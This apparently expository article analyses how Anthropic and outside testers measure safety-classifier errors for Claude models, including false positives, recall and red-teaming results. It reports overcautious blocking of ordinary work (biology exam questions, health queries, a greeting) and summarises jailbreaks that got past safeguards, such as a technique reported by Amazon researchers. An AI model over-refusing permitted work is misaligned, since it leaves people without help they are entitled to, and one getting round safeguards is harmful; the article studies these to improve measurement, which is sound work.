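When the smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

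final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means recording a filter's decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 of those the probe had passed on. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

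Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper counts all queries. The two are close as long as harmful queries are rare. If *t* is the trigger rate, and *r*, *f* and *b* again stand for recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, then

*t* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

The first term counts true catches and cannot be negative, so *f* can be at most *t*/(1 − *b*), which is barely more than 0.05%. If one query in 100,000 is harmful and the system catches them all, the false-positive rate is 0.049%. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it is 0.04%, and a fifth of the refusals are correct. The trigger rate becomes a worse approximation of the false-positive rate as a filter makes fewer false alarms, because true catches then make up more of its refusals, but it remains a good upper limit on the average false-positive rate.

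The 0.05% is again an average over all users. Cunningham and colleagues say the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no rate and do not repeat the 2025 chemistry comparison.

Anthropic says the new system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's, a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Those figures come from different tests. The 0.38% is the share of conversations refused by classifiers for chemical weapons, and the 0.05% is the share of queries refused by a system that covers a wider set of forbidden subjects. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, which is a fairer comparison. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system reduced refusals by a little under a third.

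| System | Production traffic refused | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages without a probe | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

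### Why red-teaming hours are not a miss rate

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The number of hours doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that got through.

The number of vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries isn't a miss rate either, though it resembles one more closely. It counts each successful attack once, even though an attacker could reuse that attack for any number of harmful requests. The queries in the denominator presumably include many failed experiments.

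The counts are also small. If the final system were as easy to break as the rebuilt older design, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage system without a probe, that chance would be 48%. Anthropic had changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions after testing the first two systems in the table. The evidence that the final system is the hardest to break is therefore fairly weak, though nothing in it suggests that the large reduction in computing made the system easier to break.

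The result also depends on who tests the system. No jailbreak from the bounty programme got the two-stage system that had no probe to answer all the questions in full detail. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by its classifiers. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Attacking the demo was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week.

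Red-teaming results are still worth publishing because they show roughly how much work an attack takes. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. But another test in the 2026 paper is more informative for comparing classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat, so none could look better simply by blocking more. They then ran the classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teamers. Attacks got past the best probe in about 1.4% of these exchanges.

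### Refusal tables for the main model

A system card typically reports the share of harmful requests that the model refuses or answers safely, and the share of benign requests that it refuses. Anthropic calls the first figure the harmless response rate, which is confusing because it is measured on harmful requests.

Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, scored 99.78% on the harmful-request test and refused 0.23% of benign requests, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the website LessWrong. It calls the harmful-request test "saturated", meaning that scores are too high to distinguish one model from another. The benign requests separated the models better. Opus 4.5 refused more than four times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 0.05%, and the refusals were concentrated in sensitive areas such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

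More recent rates are similarly low. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of benign requests about child safety, down from 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". The model's harmless response rate was slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

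Tests on computer security also show this trade-off. When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

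Google's safety scores are harder to interpret because Google reports them as changes from an earlier model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists a change of +0.10% for text safety compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Readers can't tell from that figure whether the earlier model failed on 1% of the prompts or on 20%. The card also states that unjustified refusals remain low. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card also gives changes from an earlier model and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its testing method. A customer could not use these changes to compare Gemini with Claude.

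A score near 100% on a fixed test set shows that a model can handle the kinds of requests in the set, and a sudden drop would show that something had gone wrong in a new version. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the size of the set. Even a perfect score on 1,000 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% on similar prompts.

Attackers do not have to send similar prompts. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to refuse harmful requests, but on its own the model blocked only 14% of the automated jailbreaks in the 2025 test. Long conversations can also produce much lower scores than single questions. For multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, *Section 8* reports scores of 94% for Mythos Preview and 64% for Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders, so some of the 30-point difference may come from the scoring rather than the model.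 Opus 5.5 improved in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

These tables also contain little information about classifiers that run alongside the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In the card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. A biologist could choose Fable 5 because of that result and still have the biology classifier interrupt ordinary work.

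## Claude Fable 5: publishing how often a filter fires

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it published how often the model's new classifiers fired. It revised the classifiers several times over the following months and released more figures, each measuring something different.

| Date (2026) | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | less than 5% | sessions in which the safeguards trigger |
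| June 9 | about 0.03% | traffic affected by a hidden safeguard |
| June 30 | over 99% | uses of one bypass technique that a retrained classifier blocks |
| August 7 | about 85% | reduction in biology fallbacks |

### Less than 5% of sessions

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The post described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When one fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic explains in the system card that developers who used the API got no automatic fallback unless they set one up. By default, they received a refusal with a reason attached.

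A session can contain many requests, so the share of sessions with a trigger is usually higher than the share of requests that trigger. If a session has *n* requests and each has the same independent chance *q* of triggering a classifier, the share of sessions with at least one trigger is

*s* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

For *s* = 5% and *n* = 20, *q* is about 0.26%, or one request in 390. It would be about 1% if sessions had five requests and about 0.05% if they had 100.

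Real requests are not independent, because a person who works on vaccines will ask about them repeatedly. For sessions of 20 requests, the launch figure is compatible with a per-request rate anywhere from 0.25%, if only one request in each affected session triggered a classifier, to 5%, if every request in those sessions did.

The unit also matters for comparisons with earlier classifiers. Anthropic had reported that its redesigned classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If sessions have 20 independent requests, the Fable 5 safeguards fire about five times as often per request, not the hundred times that a direct comparison with the 5% session rate would suggest.

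Triggers also cluster in a few fields. Anthropic wrote at launch that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back by design, because it wanted to release the model quickly even if the safeguards were too broad. If 4% of sessions concerned these subjects and all of them triggered a fallback, while 1% of other sessions did, the overall share would be 4.96%. Anthropic could truthfully describe that as less than 5%, although a biologist would lose access to Fable 5 in every working session.

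The 5% combines attempted misuse, legitimate research that Anthropic blocks on purpose, and mistakes. Anthropic did not say how large each part was, so the 5% is not a false-positive rate either. It does put an upper limit on mistaken triggers, which is useful to a company that wants a model for contract law or accounting, provided its sessions resemble the ones Anthropic counted. Anthropic called the numbers early data and published them on launch day, so they presumably came from people with early access. The rate changes with the mix of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index.

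The main model's own over-refusal rate was far lower. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's rate was 0.01% on the API and 0.59% on Claude.ai, not counting blocks by the classifiers.

At launch, Anthropic also published some evidence about misses. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the cybersecurity classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes, or 99.3%. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, and an episode counts as a catch even if the model had already done useful work by then. A filter with a 3.7% chance of firing at each turn would also take 27 turns on average to fire. Counting by session therefore makes both recall and the false alarm rate look higher than counting by turn does.

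Anthropic also had an automated attacker attempt short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns and the option of going back after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. According to the launch post, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the system card explains that participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. In a private competition, participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded.

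### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had another safeguard, which Anthropic described in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. It would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests to build the infrastructure for training them. Unlike the other new safeguards, it "will not be visible to the user". Mowshowitz quotes the details in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

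The average understates the effect on the organisations concerned. The safeguard would weaken 30% of their requests if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users and produced 1%. Anthropic gave no estimate of how many of the affected requests were attempts to build a competing model.

Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that it would hold back people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

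The low estimate did little to calm them, since the main complaint was that users would not know when an answer had been deliberately weakened. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, explained this in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. Lambert had expected and accepted extra false positives at launch, but the silent manipulation reduced Lambert's trust more than a visible restriction would have. With a visible restriction, Lambert could test Fable 5 on real work and find out where it was limited. Users cannot learn from an average rate whether a particular request was affected.

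Anthropic reversed the decision by the next day. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology. It also told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a longer explanation from Anthropic in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company reasoned that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner "with very few false positives". Someone who sees each block can keep rewording a request until it passes, so the developer has to block a wider range of wordings, including more harmless ones. Such probing requires feedback on individual requests, which a published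 average does not provide.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the part about false positives. A user who wasn't told that an answer had been weakened would probably blame the model or the prompt, and would have nothing specific to report, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that the safeguard was accurate.

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change of policy in a changelog. The rewritten section says that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research", but it omits the 0.03% estimate and doesn't give a new one. The old estimate described a safeguard that no longer existed, but removing it left readers without any figure for this safeguard just as Anthropic was warning that false positives might increase.

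### The Amazon report and the 99% figure

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

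Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier in the meantime and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is the recall on one attack that the classifier had been trained to stop, so it is weak evidence about new or adapted attacks. Anthropic did not give the number of trials with the figure. To be 95% confident that a filter stops more than 99% of attempts, a tester would need about 300 attempts without a miss.

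Even if a filter misses only 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Anthropic noted that in the few cases that pass, the model may not give enough detail to help an attacker, which makes the 1% rate less serious than it looks.

Anthropic disclosed in the same post that, along with this improvement, the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Coding was one of the main uses Anthropic advertised for Fable 5, so even a small increase could have interrupted a lot of harmless work. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was, so a programmer deciding whether to return to the model in July could not tell whether the false-positive rate had gone up by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

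### How the safety margin changes what counts as an error

Anthropic also wrote in the redeployment post that it had made the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose, much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

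A short calculation shows why a developer might choose this. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Among requests blocked close to that threshold, about 999 in 1,000 are harmless. A classifier can therefore block many harmless requests and still work well. The fallback to Opus 4.8 also reduces *C*, since the user still gets an answer, so it justifies a wider margin than outright refusals would.

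Anthropic published the categories behind its cybersecurity classifiers after the redeployment. Anthropic divides requests into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, disabling antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | block all |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot easily find | block until there are better ways to identify trusted users |
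| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign use | debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | allow; blocks are probably false positives |

Under this scheme, the number of false positives depends on how they are defined. Suppose the classifier blocks 1,000 requests: 50 from attackers, 250 high-risk requests from security professionals, 500 low-risk dual-use requests and 200 benign ones. If false positives are only the blocks that Anthropic did not intend, there are 200 (20% of blocks). If they also include everything in the safety margin, there are 700 (70%). A security professional who counts every block on legitimate work would arrive at 950 (95%).

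Anthropic has not defined false positives consistently. In the September card it defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which would seem to exclude the low-risk requests it blocks deliberately. In its August post on biology, it counts very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives. If Anthropic published a rate, it would need to state which definition it used, and ideally give separate rates for the benign and low-risk tiers.

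The margin also makes it unclear what counts as a miss. Anthropic considered the Amazon technique a minor jailbreak that had reached only the borderline zone, because every weaker model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The government had taken the same finding seriously enough to restrict the model. A miss rate that counted every request past the classifier's boundary would include the Amazon case, but one that counted only real help to attackers might not.

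Anthropic's draft framework for rating jailbreaks scores a technique on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. In one of its examples, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The seriousness of a miss can therefore change over time even if the classifier and the request stay the same.

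### Did the August update make the classifier better or only looser?

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that, in testing, reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Users would see far fewer interruptions when they asked about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and doctors would get more help with clinical tasks. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, which by then was to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

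Anthropic said the updated classifier was better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. In the technology press, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the same update as a loosening. The 85% figure is not enough to tell which description is more accurate. In the following invented example, the launch version produces 10,000 fallbacks and users make 1,000 requests that Anthropic wants to block.

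| | Launch version | Better classifier | Looser classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly blocked (of 1,000) | 990 | 980 | 600 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,010 | 520 | 900 |
| Total fallbacks | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Reduction in fallbacks | | 85% | 85% |
| Miss rate | 1% | 2% | 40% |

Both new versions reduce fallbacks by 85%, but the looser one misses 20 times as many of the requests that Anthropic wants to block. If the real update kept every correct block, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks must have been on material that Anthropic no longer wanted to block. Otherwise, that share could be lower, and part of the reduction would be new misses.

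The missing figure matters especially here because the classifier initially blocked almost all biology. Such a classifier misses very little dangerous biology, apart from requests that attackers have disguised as something else. A narrower one can at best match that recall, so misses probably stayed level or increased, and readers would want to know the size of any increase.

Anthropic addressed the question in words, writing that it had "verified the new classifier would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It also described rewriting the classifier's list of rules, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new data. Anthropic could have reduced complaints without this work by raising the threshold, so its account makes it likely that the classifier did become more accurate. But the account does not establish how many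 harmful requests now get through. "Generally" could describe a recall of 98% or of 80%, and a classifier with 80% recall would miss ten times as many harmful requests.

The June 30 post leaves out the opposite figure. Anthropic gave a number for the attack it now caught but described the additional harmless requests it flagged only in words. In August, it gave a number for the fallbacks it had removed but described the harmful content it still caught only in words. Both times, it quantified the error that had improved but not the one that might have become worse.

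This supports the charge of one-sided disclosure, though it does not show an intention to mislead. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the increase in false positives in June. In each post it was also responding to a current complaint, from a government worried about misses in June and from users annoyed by false alarms in August. But selective figures can mislead readers even when every statement is true, and someone who followed only the numbers would have seen two improvements and no drawbacks.

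Anthropic could hardly argue that recall is too sensitive to publish, since it had released a recall figure for the Amazon technique five weeks earlier. It must also have tested the new biology classifier. Readers could have judged the update if Anthropic had published, alongside the 85%, recall for the old and new versions on the same set of harmful and dual-use requests. Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did in Anthropic's own research, would have separated accuracy from strictness even more clearly.

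### What the Fable 5.1 and 5.2 releases add

In September, Anthropic came closer to disclosing both kinds of error. The cybersecurity chapter of the Fable 5.1 card reports recall on harmful requests as well as block rates on defensive work. The classifiers "fully saturate" the recall test, meaning they catch essentially everything in it. They also block far less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, though more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Changing the threshold alone could not easily produce both results, so they are better evidence of a more accurate classifier than the August post provides.

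The saturated recall test is weak evidence about disguised attacks. Against Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The defensive coding test used traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Anthropic used a language model to identify purely defensive sessions, so that model's errors affect the block rates. A separate test on finding vulnerabilities used traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged. The sample therefore excludes harmful requests the probes missed, which may make the classifiers look better than they are.

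Some of the reduction in blocks came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, while the classifiers still block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. In July, Anthropic listed finding flaws that other models cannot easily find among the high-risk uses to block. Letting through a request to find such a flaw in source code would therefore have been a miss in July but was correct by September. Readers who compare error rates across the two versions need to know how much of the difference comes from the new policy.

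The card also shows that the term "safety margin" makes changes over time hard to follow. Anthropic wrote that it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but that users would still see significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Both can be true if the classifier sorts requests more accurately, if the wider margin is relative to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5, or if Anthropic does not count deliberate blocks as false positives. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, and the card's paired tests cover only cybersecurity.

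When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, it kept strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. It directed organisations with beneficial projects to its recently expanded Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs, where they can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. This reduces false alarms for biologists and security professionals without loosening the classifiers for everyone else.

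It also makes any future trigger rate harder to interpret. If the people who trigger the classifiers most often move to Mythos, the share of Fable sessions with a fallback will fall even if the classifiers do not change. The share also falls when frustrated users leave, and the 5% does not include sessions that never take place. A researcher on genomic language models, whose remark appears with Lambert's essay, had decided not to even try talking to Fable.

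## What outsiders measured for themselves

Anyone with an account can send a model harmless questions and count how many it blocks. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when Claude Fable 5's classifiers block an API request, the response includes the policy area that triggered them, so outsiders can count blocks by subject. The API labels these blocks as refusals, and most evaluators do too. In 2026, benchmarking firms, medical researchers, biologists and a pseudonymous tester published counts. Their figures show some of what Anthropic's average of less than 5% of sessions leaves out. Outsiders have measured misses much less often.

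### Benchmark scores with and without the fallback

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with Claude Opus 4.8 set up to answer whenever the classifiers fired. Opus took over on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and most of those tasks were science questions. It took over on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but only 2% of GDPval-AA, a test of real-world work tasks. The 8% figure therefore depends on how much science the index includes.

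The effect on scores can be much larger in a single field. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model refused many biology and cybersecurity questions, so the firm also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

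If both scores come from the same run, the classifiers blocked between about 38% and 44% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Opus must have correctly answered 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62% of all the questions in place of Fable 5, so the classifiers blocked at least that share. They cannot have blocked more than 44.44%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.56% correctly itself. Counting refusals as failures lowered the firm's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a customer who looked only at the index would conclude that the filters hardly mattered.

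Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself, reported a figure in between, with Fable 5 refusing about 35% of the tasks. This figure is less certain than the others. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus stepped in, and the combined rate was 22.0%. If the combined rate is a weighted average of the other two, Opus stepped in on only about 15% of the tasks, so the 35% may have a different denominator.

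The filters on the next version, Fable 5.1, still affected some tests heavily. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models took over on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and on 195 of 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The SRE Bench score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with the fallbacks and 10.69% (28 tasks) when tasks that used a fallback counted as failures. Fable 5.1 thus solved 28 of the 67 tasks it finished alone (42%), while the fallback runs solved 32 of 195 (16%). Some of that gap may be due to the classifiers firing on harder tasks, but it suggests that a fallback can be a poor substitute.

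| Test | Model | Share of tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (work tasks) | Fable 5 | 2% |
| Intelligence Index | Fable 5 | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5 | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 38–44%, derived from the scores |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 9% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 74% |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because the evaluators did not sort the blocked tasks into harmless and dangerous ones. Most exam questions are presumably harmless, but some cybersecurity tasks require exactly the skills that Anthropic meant to restrict. Changes of unit also make it harder to compare results over time. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens in its index. The earlier 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable, because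 a long answer counts for more than a short one in a share of tokens.

### A probe of 120 exam questions

One small test did separate harmless subjects from sensitive ones. The pseudonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, an exam-style test that Anthropic had also used in 2025. The tester sent each question separately to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8. Opus answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them.

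| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| All | 43 of 120 | 36% | 28–45% |

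The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each result. With *p* for the measured rate and *n* for the number of questions, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.358 × 0.642/120) ≈ 0.044

Going about 1.96 standard errors either side of 36% gives a range of 27% to 44%. This method fails for small samples with extreme results. For 15 blocks out of 15, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that 15 questions are enough to determine the rate exactly. The table uses the Wilson interval, which corrects for this and gives 28% to 45% overall. The tester would have needed about 2,200 questions to estimate the overall rate to within two percentage points.

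The tester emphasised that the classifiers blocked high-school biology more often than virology, even though virology is closer to what they are supposed to stop. The sample is too small to establish that difference, because a gap of 15 against 11 or wider would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The contrast between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance and is the most useful result of the probe. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes.

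Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, because the overall 36% also depends on which subjects the tester chose. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, the rate would have been 43 of 75, or 57%. The tester also used the first 15 questions in each subject's list instead of a random selection, and ran them at a single point in time through a single client, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The tester warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier without changing the model. In the probe's favour, the tester used a script to determine whether each question counted as blocked, and the write-up lists the questions and code needed to repeat the probe.

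### Health questions and medical exams

Larger studies found the same pattern in medicine. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 commonly searched questions into Claude's web interface between June 9 and 12. The classifiers sent 243 of them (48.6%, interval 44% to 53%) to Opus 4.8 before Fable 5 had written anything, and cut off another 21 answers partway through. Adiniaev and colleagues consider the cut-off answers more worrying because they can leave out the qualification that usually follows.

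They caution that their count of prompts is not directly comparable with Anthropic's count of sessions. But they asked each question in its own session, so the classifiers also interrupted about half of the sessions. Longer sessions would have given the classifiers more chances to fire, so the difference in units cannot explain the gap between 48.6% and less than 5%, though the difference in subject matter can.

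Redirection rates varied widely within medicine. The classifiers redirected 32 of 36 questions about cancer but only 5 of 19 about mental health. They redirected 47 of the 54 questions containing the word "cured" and none of the 21 about treatment. A question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips went to Opus, while Fable 5 answered the same question about high blood pressure. These examples suggest that vocabulary affects redirection, but the researchers did not reword questions systematically, so they could not separate the effect of a word from that of the topic.

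Adiniaev and colleagues had no one independently judge whether every question was harmless, and they did not record whether Opus then gave a good answer. The 48.6% is therefore a fallback rate and is weak evidence about the quality of what users received. They also took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which overrepresents questions that start with "Can". When they reweighted the results to match the full set of 3,173, the rate was still between 47.5% and 48.8%.

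For comparison, they sent the same questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95 of them (19%). Fable 5 had redirected only 25 of those 95. If the two filters differed only in strictness, the stricter one should have caught most of what the other caught. Two developers' filters can evidently make quite different mistakes on the same questions, and comparing their average rates would not reveal this.

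Refusal rates were lower in tests on medical exams, with one exception. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, counted refusals separately from wrong answers on eight benchmarks. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 12.4% of specialist board questions. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the same questions. But on RareBench, where the model must suggest rare diseases from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases (99.4%). The researchers suspected that their prompt, which told the model to act as a clinical decision system, had set off the filter. When they repeated the refused cases with a neutral prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them.

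These refusals made Fable 5's medical knowledge look weaker than it was. It got 79.7% of the licensing questions right when refusals counted as wrong, and 96.6% of the ones it answered. The second figure can't be fairly compared with the other models' scores, because those models had to answer every question. But of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all got 215 right, so difficulty does not explain most of the loss. None of the 1,945 refusals across the study led to a fallback. This matches the API's default setting, in which the fallback is off until a developer turns it on, though Okonkwo and colleagues saw a conflict with Anthropic's description of the system.

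All these studies describe the filters as they were before August 7, when Anthropic announced a cut of about 85% in biology fallbacks. If that cut applied evenly, the rate for the consumer health questions would drop from 48.6% to about 7%. It may have dropped further, since Anthropic singled out symptoms and lab results as subjects it had improved.

### A researcher blocked at "hello"

An average over subjects can still hide what happens to an individual user. Claburn (2026), in The Register story *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, described a bug report by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In Claude Code, the classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!".

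A likely cause is that the classifier reads more than the user's words. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, summarises Famulare's own diagnosis. Claude Code sends a long preamble with every request, including the names of any outside tools the user has connected, and one of Famulare's tools had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name. This is one user's inference from six sessions, but it would explain why a greeting set off a biology filter. It also fits the MMLU probe, in which the standard preamble alone did not trigger the classifier on any of the 45 questions on unrelated subjects sent through the same client.

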